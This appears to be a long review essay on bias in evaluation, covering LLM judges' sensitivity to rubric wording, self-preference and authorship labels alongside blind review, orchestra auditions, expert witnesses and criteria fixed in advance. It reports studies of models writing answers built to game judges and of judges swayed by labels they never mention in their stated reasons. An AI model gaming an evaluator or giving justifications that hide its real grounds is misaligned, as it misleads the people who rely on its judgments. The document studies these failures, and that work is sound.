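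Milder changes to a rubric's layout seem to do less harm. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics that listed the descriptions of the score levels from best to worst or in random order, and rubrics that replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.57 with the original rubric and between 0.56 and 0.60 with the altered ones. The small model Qwen3-8B was less stable. On 320 chatbot answers, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the descriptions were in random order.

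These correlations can miss an overall rise or fall in scores. If new labels lowered every score by half a point, the correlation would stay the same, but more texts would fail a fixed pass mark.

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had the same judges assess each criterion in a separate call and the whole list at once. On medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations.

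The second figure mostly follows from the first, though it sounds much worse. If each of ten verdicts has an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten match only 0.887¹⁰, or about 30%, of the time. Still, the mismatches weren't ordinary random variation, since the judges' verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when the same evaluation was repeated. Training a judge to imitate the verdicts it gave when assessing criteria separately helped on some benchmarks, but it didn't improve Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Assessing each criterion separately avoids the problem but requires more calls. It also prevents anyone from changing the other verdicts by adding a harmless-looking criterion.

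### Does the judge apply the criterion it is given?

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's pass or fail verdict from the text of the criterion, without the answer or the conversation. It did better than chance on both HealthBench and a benchmark of research questions. If a judge bases its verdict on the answer, the criterion alone shouldn't reveal much about the result.

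A classifier could predict many failures just by identifying difficult criteria, even if the judge is unbiased. For example, a criterion that requires the exact dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that requires a polite tone. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests in which they reversed either the answer or the criterion.

In the first experiment, another model wrote one answer designed to meet a criterion and one designed to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second experiment, the answer stayed the same, but the criterion was rewritten to mean the opposite. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

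Some of those unchanged verdicts may have been correct. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and the reversed criterion, "advises against seeing a doctor". The rewriting model may also have made mistakes, although the researchers checked its work. The low rates are still worrying, especially the first one, but they come from a single small judge and are weak evidence about current large models.

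Larger judges can follow a criterion's wording, but they still have to interpret it. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) review research by Hu and colleagues, who found that language models often replaced the definition of a criterion with their own and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Chehbouni and colleagues also show that several teams tested judges on SummEval's fluency ratings with different definitions and scales from those the human raters had used. One prompt contrasted "perfect fluency" with "disfluency", a word for a speech problem. In such a test, a judge may disagree with the human raters because it was given a different definition or scale.

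Human examiners have the same difficulty when a rule is ambiguous. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a Thai bar exam candidate reached the right result but didn't cite the supporting section of the law. The marking regulation didn't settle how serious this omission was. Three human examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 marks. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all chose a middle course, crediting the reasoning but deducting something for the missing citation.

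This was just one answer, but it shows why agreement among judges can be misleading. The three models agreed on a reading that the regulation didn't require, while the examiners' disagreement revealed that the regulation needed clarifying. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that when an LLM judge must return a label, it settles questions of meaning that people might otherwise have debated.

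### Vague criteria and specific ones

A vague criterion makes it easier for a judge to reward the wrong thing. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge might give a high score to a fluent answer that promises customers 60 days to return electronics, even though the shop's policy allows only 30. The example is invented, but the team also measured how often judges gave high scores to answers that violated the intent of a criterion.

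For each criterion, one model wrote answers meant to score well without deserving it. A judge scored them out of 10, and a third model, which didn't see the scores, decided whether each answer that scored 7 or more violated the criterion's purpose. Those that did counted as successes. The success rate was 46.4% with criteria that the researchers had extracted from human preferences. The researchers then had a model rewrite the criteria to make them harder to exploit, for example by listing things that should earn no credit or by capping the score when something essential was missing. This reduced the success rate to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed.

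These percentages don't show how often judges make such mistakes with ordinary answers, since every answer was written to deceive. In a comparison with human reviewers, the majority considered only 72.7% of the violations reported by the third model genuine.

More detail alone didn't make a rubric safer. Before the rewriting, the researchers' fairly specific criteria were easier to exploit than those from two other methods, where attempts succeeded 33.0% and 29.7% of the time. Roy and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion gives a dishonest writer a precise target. For instance, a writer could satisfy a rule that rewards "at least three cited sources" with three irrelevant citations. Stating what should not count did help, but it requires some idea of how an answer might go wrong.

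The content of the criteria modestly affected how often judges preferred the same answers as people. Agreement rose from 65.0% with the original criteria to 68.6% when the team kept only those that tended to favour the answers people had chosen. Even with the improved criteria, the smallest of the three judges did worse than with no criteria.

### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

A rubric that lists skill and teamwork without weights doesn't determine a winner between candidates A and B in the earlier hiring example, because one is more skilled and the other is better at teamwork. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges recognise such cases.

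The researchers first told each judge which response was better on each of five criteria, so the judge did not have to work this out from the answers. The judge could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to answer that the result was undetermined. The instructions prohibited weighting the criteria or counting how many each response won.

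Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled all the easy cases correctly. But in the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then swapped the two responses to see which choices depended on the order. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response in both orders. It was always the response that won more criteria, although the prompt had prohibited deciding that way.

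When the researchers turned reasoning on in a further test of three models, violations fell to 2 in 9,720 judgments. However, reasoning can't supply weights that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged written responses without a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria, it named a winner in 29.8% of 400 cases without stating the trade-off it had relied on. It also made mistakes when the rule was explicit but it had to assess the criteria itself. It named a winner in 16 of the 45 cases where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, perhaps because it had scored the criteria differently.

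People can also score the same criteria very differently. When Pan and colleagues applied their strict rule to human raters' scores on each criterion, the result was the opposite of the same rater's overall preference in only 0.6% of cases. When they replaced each rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores, this rose to 28.8%. A precise rule for combining scores is therefore not enough to reproduce someone's judgment if others would score the criteria differently.

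Because LLM judges tend to count criteria, an interested party may be able to influence the result by splitting one criterion into several. When one criterion favoured each candidate, none of the six models consistently preferred either. But if candidate A's supporter divides technical skill into coding and system design, and A is better at both, A wins two criteria to one. Management can similarly make a cost seem more likely to an auditor by dividing it into several categories. Pan and colleagues did not test this tactic, and a judge that reasons carefully might resist it.

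### Changing how the case is presented

The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer even when the criteria stay the same. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", giving opposite advice.

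The preprint version describes a preregistered study with 490 people, who didn't share the bias toward "no". Among the models, only GPT-4o lacked it. Cheung and colleagues trace both biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. The study concerned advice, but many rubrics also consist of yes-or-no questions. If a judge had the same bias, it would be more likely to fail an answer when asked "Is the answer free of false claims?" than when asked "Does the answer contain false claims?" Asking both questions would be an easy way to check for the bias.

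In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up, because those studies had partly measured the layout of the question.

The order of evidence is a more realistic concern in court. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Poland. The models rated how likely each defendant was to be guilty on a scale from 1 to 10. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. In an earlier study with the same cases, people, including judges and prosecutors, gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. Order also affected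 GPT-4o's ratings and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2's. Prompts that asked for legal expertise, careful thought or explicit reasons didn't reliably remove the effect.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had decided the same case resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge by changing the prompt, but this didn't work.

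The model may have been less biased than the judges, since sympathy for a defendant isn't usually a legal reason to reverse a conviction. But the judges may have thought that the law left them some discretion, and 31 people spread over four versions of a case are too few to show much about judges in general. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, in which judges kept their political values out of two legal problems. Sympathy for an individual may be harder to set aside than political values, or the appeal may have left more room for it. A model that resists an emotional portrayal can still be sensitive to the order of the evidence, as GPT-4o was in the Polish cases.

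### Criteria proposed by an interested party

No published study seems to have measured how often an LLM judge changes its verdict when a candidate, litigant, vendor or user proposes a criterion, as the lawyer did in telling a Texas jury to think about miles driven. The nearest evidence comes from these experiments, in which the researchers chose the criteria themselves.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cases in which applying a legal rule would lead to an unjust result. Across about 50,000 decisions in six experiments, the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide according to justice. People, including judges, balanced the two. Asking the models to give reasons had little effect.

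These results support the earlier argument that whoever writes the instructions can decide the verdict, at least when the choice is between two broad standards. Someone with a stake in the verdict wouldn't necessarily have the same influence. If a job application says that teamwork matters most, a good judge should treat that as the applicant's claim rather than an instruction.

An evaluated model sometimes helps write the rubric. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, used the model Sabiá-4 to turn official answers into criteria and then to grade 21 models, including itself. The paper acknowledges the potential circularity. The official answers limit how far the criteria can favour Sabiá-4, but without a second, independent rubric, we can't tell whether its score benefited.

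The author of a rubric can also gain from what it leaves out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that a judge "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". A vendor whose product is fast but unreliable could propose a rubric that never mentions reliability, and the resulting ranking might be misleading even if every score were accurate. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommendations for using LLM judges, advises users to record how they defined and validated their criteria and whose values the standard reflects, which would make such an omission easier to notice.

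A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take pairs of applications like those of A and B, where the winner depends on how the criteria are weighted, and add a sentence arguing for a randomly chosen criterion. They could also randomise whether the sentence comes from the employer, a neutral expert or one of the candidates. If the sentence swayed the verdict equally often whoever it came from, the judge would be making no allowance for the candidate's interest. Repeating the test with fixed weights in the rubric would show whether the sentence could override explicit instructions or only influence the verdict when the rubric gives no weights.

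## Trials of blind evaluation

Blind evaluation withholds irrelevant information that could sway the evaluator, such as who made the work, who is paying the evaluator, earlier scores, or what other people have concluded. Most of the evidence, for both people and LLM judges, is about hiding who made the work.

### Who made the work

The clearest experiment on people used a finance paper whose two authors had very different reputations. Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. In *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Smith and Inoua are also co-authors of the study. The table covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so a name could not have affected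 who agreed to take part.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name even thought more highly of the figures and tables. Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's helped the paper more than showing Inoua's hurt it.

The result comes from a single paper. Inoua's disadvantage is also less certain at journals that name the author in the invitation, because when the invitation named him, the people who still agreed to review were milder and the difference from full anonymity was no longer significant. Smith's advantage remained. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* describes other studies with incompatible conclusions, partly because randomised trials are so hard to run. *Does single blind peer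 review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers were underrepresented where reviewers could see authors' names, but those conferences may also differ in other ways.

The most famous evidence for blind evaluation, from orchestra auditions, is much weaker. Most major American orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s, and some laid carpet to muffle footsteps that could reveal a musician's sex. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied eight orchestras' records, covering 7,065 people. To allow for differences in talent, they compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen. The table shows how the screen changed a woman's chance of advancing relative to a man's. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

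| Round | Effect (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal afterwards | +11 | −2 to 24 |
| Preliminary, semifinal afterwards | −3 | −52 to 47 |
| Semifinal | −24 | −50 to 3 |
| Final | +33 | −2 to 69 |

Every interval includes zero. The estimate for finals depends on very few people. Among musicians who played finals both with and without a screen, women won 4 of 17 attempts with one and 2 of 23 without. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary result in semifinals, but thought the weight of the evidence favoured the screen.

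Critics took up the statistics almost two decades later. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a blog post, points out that only one result fell below the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.042), and that its *p*-value rises to 0.33 after a correction for eight tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Reason's *Junk science*, objected to "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large". But as The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) replies, noisy data don't prove there was no effect. The intervals are consistent with either a large benefit or none.

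Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees that could see the candidates may have deliberately advanced women in the semifinals, which a screen would also prevent. *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), an article by the advocacy group Independent Women, reports that hiding applicants' identities reduced the shortlisting of women in a randomised trial by the Australian government with more than 2,000 managers. Blinding removes favouritism towards any group, so it may not always help the same one.

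### Authorship labels in LLM judging

LLM judges often seem to rate their own work higher, but this may be because the text is better or written in a style the model tends to score highly. To avoid this problem, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences rather than write their own text. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

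Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues controlled for selection quality and judge harshness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

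They then described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

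A second experiment, with research proposals, found a smaller effect of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so generosity alone does not explain its effect.

Labels that describe a person can have larger effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions, one of which gave no source, for 192,000 ratings in total. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. When the prompt credited the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models.

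The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. It scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

These figures measure agreement with political statements rather than marks for quality, so they may overstate how much a label would change an essay's grade. The direction of the label's effect also varied. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the supposed author was Chinese. Three of the four models agreed less with statements labelled as their own, which is the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. Because the direction varies, an operator can't cancel a label's effect with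 a standard correction.

DeepSeek at least mentioned the nationality in its reasoning. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention the details they were given about each text's origin. The two models chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added two lines to the prompt describing who had written each text, or when. They then swapped the descriptions and counted how often each model chose the first text.

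| Judge and task | Label on first text / second text | First text chosen | After swapping the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert / unknown | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human / LLM | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini, stories | Human / LLM | 83% | 61% |

Some other differences were only three to seven points, or a few pairs, and could be noise. A date can also be relevant, because a factual answer from 1950 may be outdated. That would explain why dates affected both judges more on answers than on stories. But it doesn't explain why the judges never mentioned a label in their written justifications and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a later study, likewise concludes that judges often decide for reasons they don't acknowledge. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore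 a poor way to check whether blinding is necessary.

### Who is paying

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed a way to stop expert witnesses from favouring the side that hired them. A litigant would ask an intermediary to choose and pay an expert, who would review the case without knowing which side wanted the opinion.

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 67%. Blinded experts also moved damages by more than $100,000. A later study, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, found that blinded experts also seemed more credible to juries that deliberated, though other facts of the case still mattered.

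These trials measured how jurors react to a blinded expert, not whether blinding makes the expert more accurate. Still, the advantage in court gives litigants a selfish reason to use blinded experts, and the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* promotes them to trial lawyers for that reason.

A lawyer can also consult several experts and call only the one with a helpful opinion. The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach calls this "expert mining", and Robertson, in a reply to him, treats it as one form of selection bias. If 30% of qualified experts would support the plaintiff, a plaintiff's lawyer who consults five blinded experts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one who does, and jurors would trust that expert more than an unblinded one. Blinding therefore works best alongside a rule that makes lawyers disclose every expert they consulted.

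Nobody seems to have run an equivalent trial on LLM judges. The operator can easily leave the client's name out of the prompt, but selective reporting may be the bigger problem. A vendor could score its product with a dozen judge models in an afternoon and publish only the most favorable result.

### What others have already concluded

Forensic examiners often learn information about a suspect that is irrelevant to the evidence they are examining. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that demonstrate confirmation bias.

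Examiners need some information about the suspect, because they must eventually compare the evidence with the suspect's fingerprints or handwriting. Itiel Dror and colleagues therefore recommend linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. A handwriting expert, for example, assesses the letter forms in the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The expanded version described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* excludes irrelevant information and starts with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least biasing.

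The FBI moved toward a linear approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the change was partly a response to an official finding of circular reasoning, in which examiners work backwards from the suspect's print to what they see in the evidence.

Showing evaluators the physical evidence before the context doesn't always help. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* tested how participants classified deaths from a single gunshot wound. They relied more on the circumstances of the death than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and changed their initial conclusions to fit the circumstances. Recording an early opinion still lets a reviewer see what changed after the evaluator learned the context.

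A computer science conference tried the same order in peer review. Reviewers learned the authors' names only after submitting a first review, which they could then revise. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, reports that reviewers changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews. The changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions. Perhaps the first review protected these reviewers because the names, unlike the information given to the people who classified deaths, were not needed for the decision.

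An earlier score or label in an LLM judge's prompt is equivalent to a colleague's conclusion, and the operator can remove it before running the judge.

### Why a model is easier to blind

A person can't forget a name on request, so the organiser has to withhold it from the start. Huber and colleagues made sure nobody posted or presented their paper before they finished collecting data, because a reviewer could otherwise have found the authors with a web search. An LLM judge that works only from its prompt can't search, although it may recognise a well-known text from its training. If someone includes a label by mistake, they can delete it and rerun the same judge, which keeps no memory of it.

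Blinding human reviewers also requires authors to cooperate. The physics publisher IOP encouraged authors to anonymise their papers but didn't require it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 of its journals and found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to anonymise. Under a voluntary policy, reviewers might start to treat anonymity as a sign that an author is unknown. For an LLM judge, the program that prepares the prompts can remove every name without the authors' help.

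### What leaks through

Removing a name leaves other clues to who made something. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even though none of the models had written anything. But the judges did not favour their own selections until a label identified them, so a clue that a classifier can detect doesn't necessarily affect the verdict.

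AI judges often favour certain writers of ordinary text even when they aren't told who wrote it. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates. Nine of the models scored the applications without being told who had written them. When the judges saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that applicants can run on a laptop, lost 0.53. In the worst combination of writers, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters.

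This happened without the judges needing to recognise the writer. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the effect to measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely the letter matches the job advertisement. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reaches a similar view after reanalysing an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference is within the range of chance, though the analysis could have missed a preference of three points or less. Pagan and colleagues did find some self-preference in several newer models, but almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5.

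Anonymous job applications also contain clues to a candidate's ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested could identify both traits almost perfectly (scoring above 0.9 out of 1), as could human volunteers. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while activities and hobbies revealed the most about gender.

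The 18 models also treated the versions differently. When each version competed with a plain CV that had the same qualifications, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest win rates averaged 6.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gap among eight groups, but their order was fairly consistent across models, with Chinese men usually at the top. Asking the models for a short explanation slightly widened the average gap.

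Tan and colleagues used deliberately stereotypical clues, so their figures don't estimate discrimination against real applicants. A model might also have favored a robotics club because it suggests technical skill. That can't fully explain the results, because all four models tested still chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often when only the languages differed.

### What blinding costs

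An employer could hide languages and hobbies too, but a job that involves Tamil-speaking customers may need someone who speaks Tamil. The earlier formula for combining estimates shows when hiding information increases error. Suppose an author's reputation is an unbiased guide to a paper's quality, with four times the error variance of the reviewer's own reading. A reviewer does best by giving reputation a weight of 0.2, which reduces error variance by 20%, and blinding loses that improvement. But a reviewer who gives reputation a weight of 0.5 has an error variance of 0.5² + 0.5² × 4, or 1.25 times that of the reading alone, and would do better blind. Blinding reduces error whenever the reviewer would give reputation a weight above 0.4.

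Huber and colleagues can't tell which side of that line their reviewers were on, because nobody knows how good the paper was. In the study of gunshot deaths, hiding the circumstances would probably have done more harm than good, because the autopsy helped relatively little in distinguishing one manner of death from another.

Withholding relevant information can strengthen the influence of irrelevant clues. A judge with only a cover letter has little to go on except style. When Pagan and colleagues also gave the judges the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage from using a particular model to write the letter fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points.

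If context is both useful and likely to bias the verdict, an operator can run the LLM judge twice, once without the context and once with it, and send the case to a person when the verdicts differ.

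## Trials of criteria fixed in advance

An evaluator can choose whichever weights make a favourite candidate win. Blinding can't prevent this, because the evaluator still has to see the candidates' qualifications. The usual remedy is to commit to the criteria, and preferably their weights, before seeing the cases.

### Hiring a police chief

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen ran the best-known test of this remedy in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants considered applicants for police chief who were either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. The researchers varied whether each record belonged to a man or a woman.

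Participants tended to favour the man because they treated whichever qualifications he had as more important for the job, not because they thought he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record. When the job was professor of women's studies, they shifted the criteria in favour of the woman.

In the last experiment, some participants rated the importance of each qualification before they learned the applicant's gender. They showed no bias towards the man, while the other participants did. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination and were not just an excuse for it.

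The samples were small, and a much larger study did not find the original bias. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-authored, combined materials from Uhlmann and Cohen's first experiment and a 2007 follow-up. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman (*d* = 0.13), and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the result, 184 had expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

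The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria either. But participants who considered themselves especially objective tended to choose criteria that favoured the woman, whereas in the original study people who saw themselves as objective had chosen criteria that favoured the man. An evaluator's confidence in their own objectivity is therefore a poor reason to let them choose the criteria late.

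Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the study. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, which suggests that some were trying not to look sexist. If so, the replication doesn't show how they would hire in private.

The bias that commitment was supposed to remove did not reappear in Tierney and colleagues' results, which undermines the evidence that commitment works in hiring. They did not repeat the commitment experiment, so their results don't show that commitment fails.

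### Choosing the method before seeing the result

Better evidence for commitment comes from a large experiment by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Parents and people who planned to have children read about two studies comparing day care with care at home. One assigned children to each kind of care at random, and the other used statistics to match similar children. Some participants said which method was more valid before they learned the results.

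Participants who hadn't committed to a method rejected the method and findings of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Committing to a method eliminated this effect, as Ebersole had predicted in a preregistered plan.

The bias came from participants' beliefs rather than their hopes. Some participants thought home care was better but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope day care was just as good. They still favoured the method that supported their belief. Because their hopes had no clear effect, the experiment couldn't show whether commitment restrains an evaluator who wants a particular result.

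Judging a method by its results can be rational. Suppose a method is equally likely to be good, giving the right answer 90% of the time, or useless, giving it half the time. Someone who is 80% sure that home care is better than day care then learns that the method favoured day care. The probability of that result is 0.26 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) if the method is good and 0.5 if it is useless. The chance that the method is good therefore falls from 50% to about 34% (0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5)).

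An evaluator who commits to criteria in advance gives up this information. That is a real loss if their belief is well founded, but someone with a baseless belief would make the same adjustment just as confidently.

### Structured scoring in hiring and grading

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of research on hiring methods and estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Fixed criteria account for only part of this difference, because the standard questions also make candidates easier to compare.

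An experiment by David Quinn (2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of the criteria. More than 1,500 teachers graded a piece of writing by a child whose name suggested that he was either Black or white. When teachers judged, without further guidance, whether the writing was at grade level, they rated it lower if the child seemed to be Black. When they used a rubric with clearly defined criteria, there was no detectable difference. The researcher supplied the rubric, so no teacher could adapt it to the child.

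However, more consistent marks are not necessarily better. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in education. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they separate the criteria, fit the task and come with examples or training, but that a rubric doesn't make a judgment valid by itself. For example, two teachers can agree on a student's spelling when the exam was supposed to test argument.

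### Who writes the criteria

Fixing a rubric in advance stops people from changing the criteria to suit a case. But if an interested party wrote the rubric, it also stops others from correcting that party's influence later. For example, a vendor whose rubric leaves out reliability benefits even more if the buyer can't add it after seeing how often the product fails.

Criteria have to be fixed early and by someone who doesn't gain from them. Interested parties already know their own strengths, so they can choose criteria that favor them even if the rubric is frozen before anyone submits an application.

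However, there is a good case for letting the people being assessed help develop the criteria. They often know the work better than the assessors do, and may notice that a criterion rewards the wrong thing. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, an international group that works on how institutions evaluate research, supports this in *Criteria developed by those being assessed* (2026). It suggests involving potential applicants before a funding call opens, partly to be inclusive and reduce bias. The funder or other evaluating body must still take final responsibility for the criteria.

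The idea comes from SCOPE, a five-step framework for planning evaluations. CoARA's *SCOPE Framework* lists "evaluate with the evaluated" as one of its principles, meaning that the communities under evaluation should help design the process and interpret its results. *SCOPE Framework for Research Evaluation*, from INORMS, an international network of research managers, also recommends using the framework to check existing evaluations. The UK's higher education funding bodies used SCOPE when developing a new national system for assessing university research, according to a case study by INORMS (2021).

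These are recommendations for good practice, not trials, so they don't show whether the resulting criteria are fairer. The argument is strongest when applicants have different interests. If one university wants more weight on publications and another wants more on public benefit, neither can easily control the outcome. The argument is weaker when applicants all want the same thing. For example, established researchers might agree on criteria that reward a long record, while the newcomers who would lose out are absent from the meeting.

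Applicants can propose criteria and point out problems, and a body with no stake in the result can still choose the final criteria before applications arrive.

### LLM judges that favour their own work

A neutral rubric helps only if the judge applies it fairly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether detailed criteria prevent LLM judges from favouring their own work. Twelve models produced answers and then judged one another's, giving a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The prompts did not reveal which model had written an answer.

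On two of the benchmarks, a computer could check whether an answer met each criterion. The criteria in IFEval are simple instructions, such as using no commas, and those in LiveCodeBench are tests that a program must pass. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes).

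A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is equally lenient with every model doesn't get a high ratio. The table shows six of the judges. The last column covers HealthBench, whose medical criteria are more subjective. A program can't check them, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the correct answer.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
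| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
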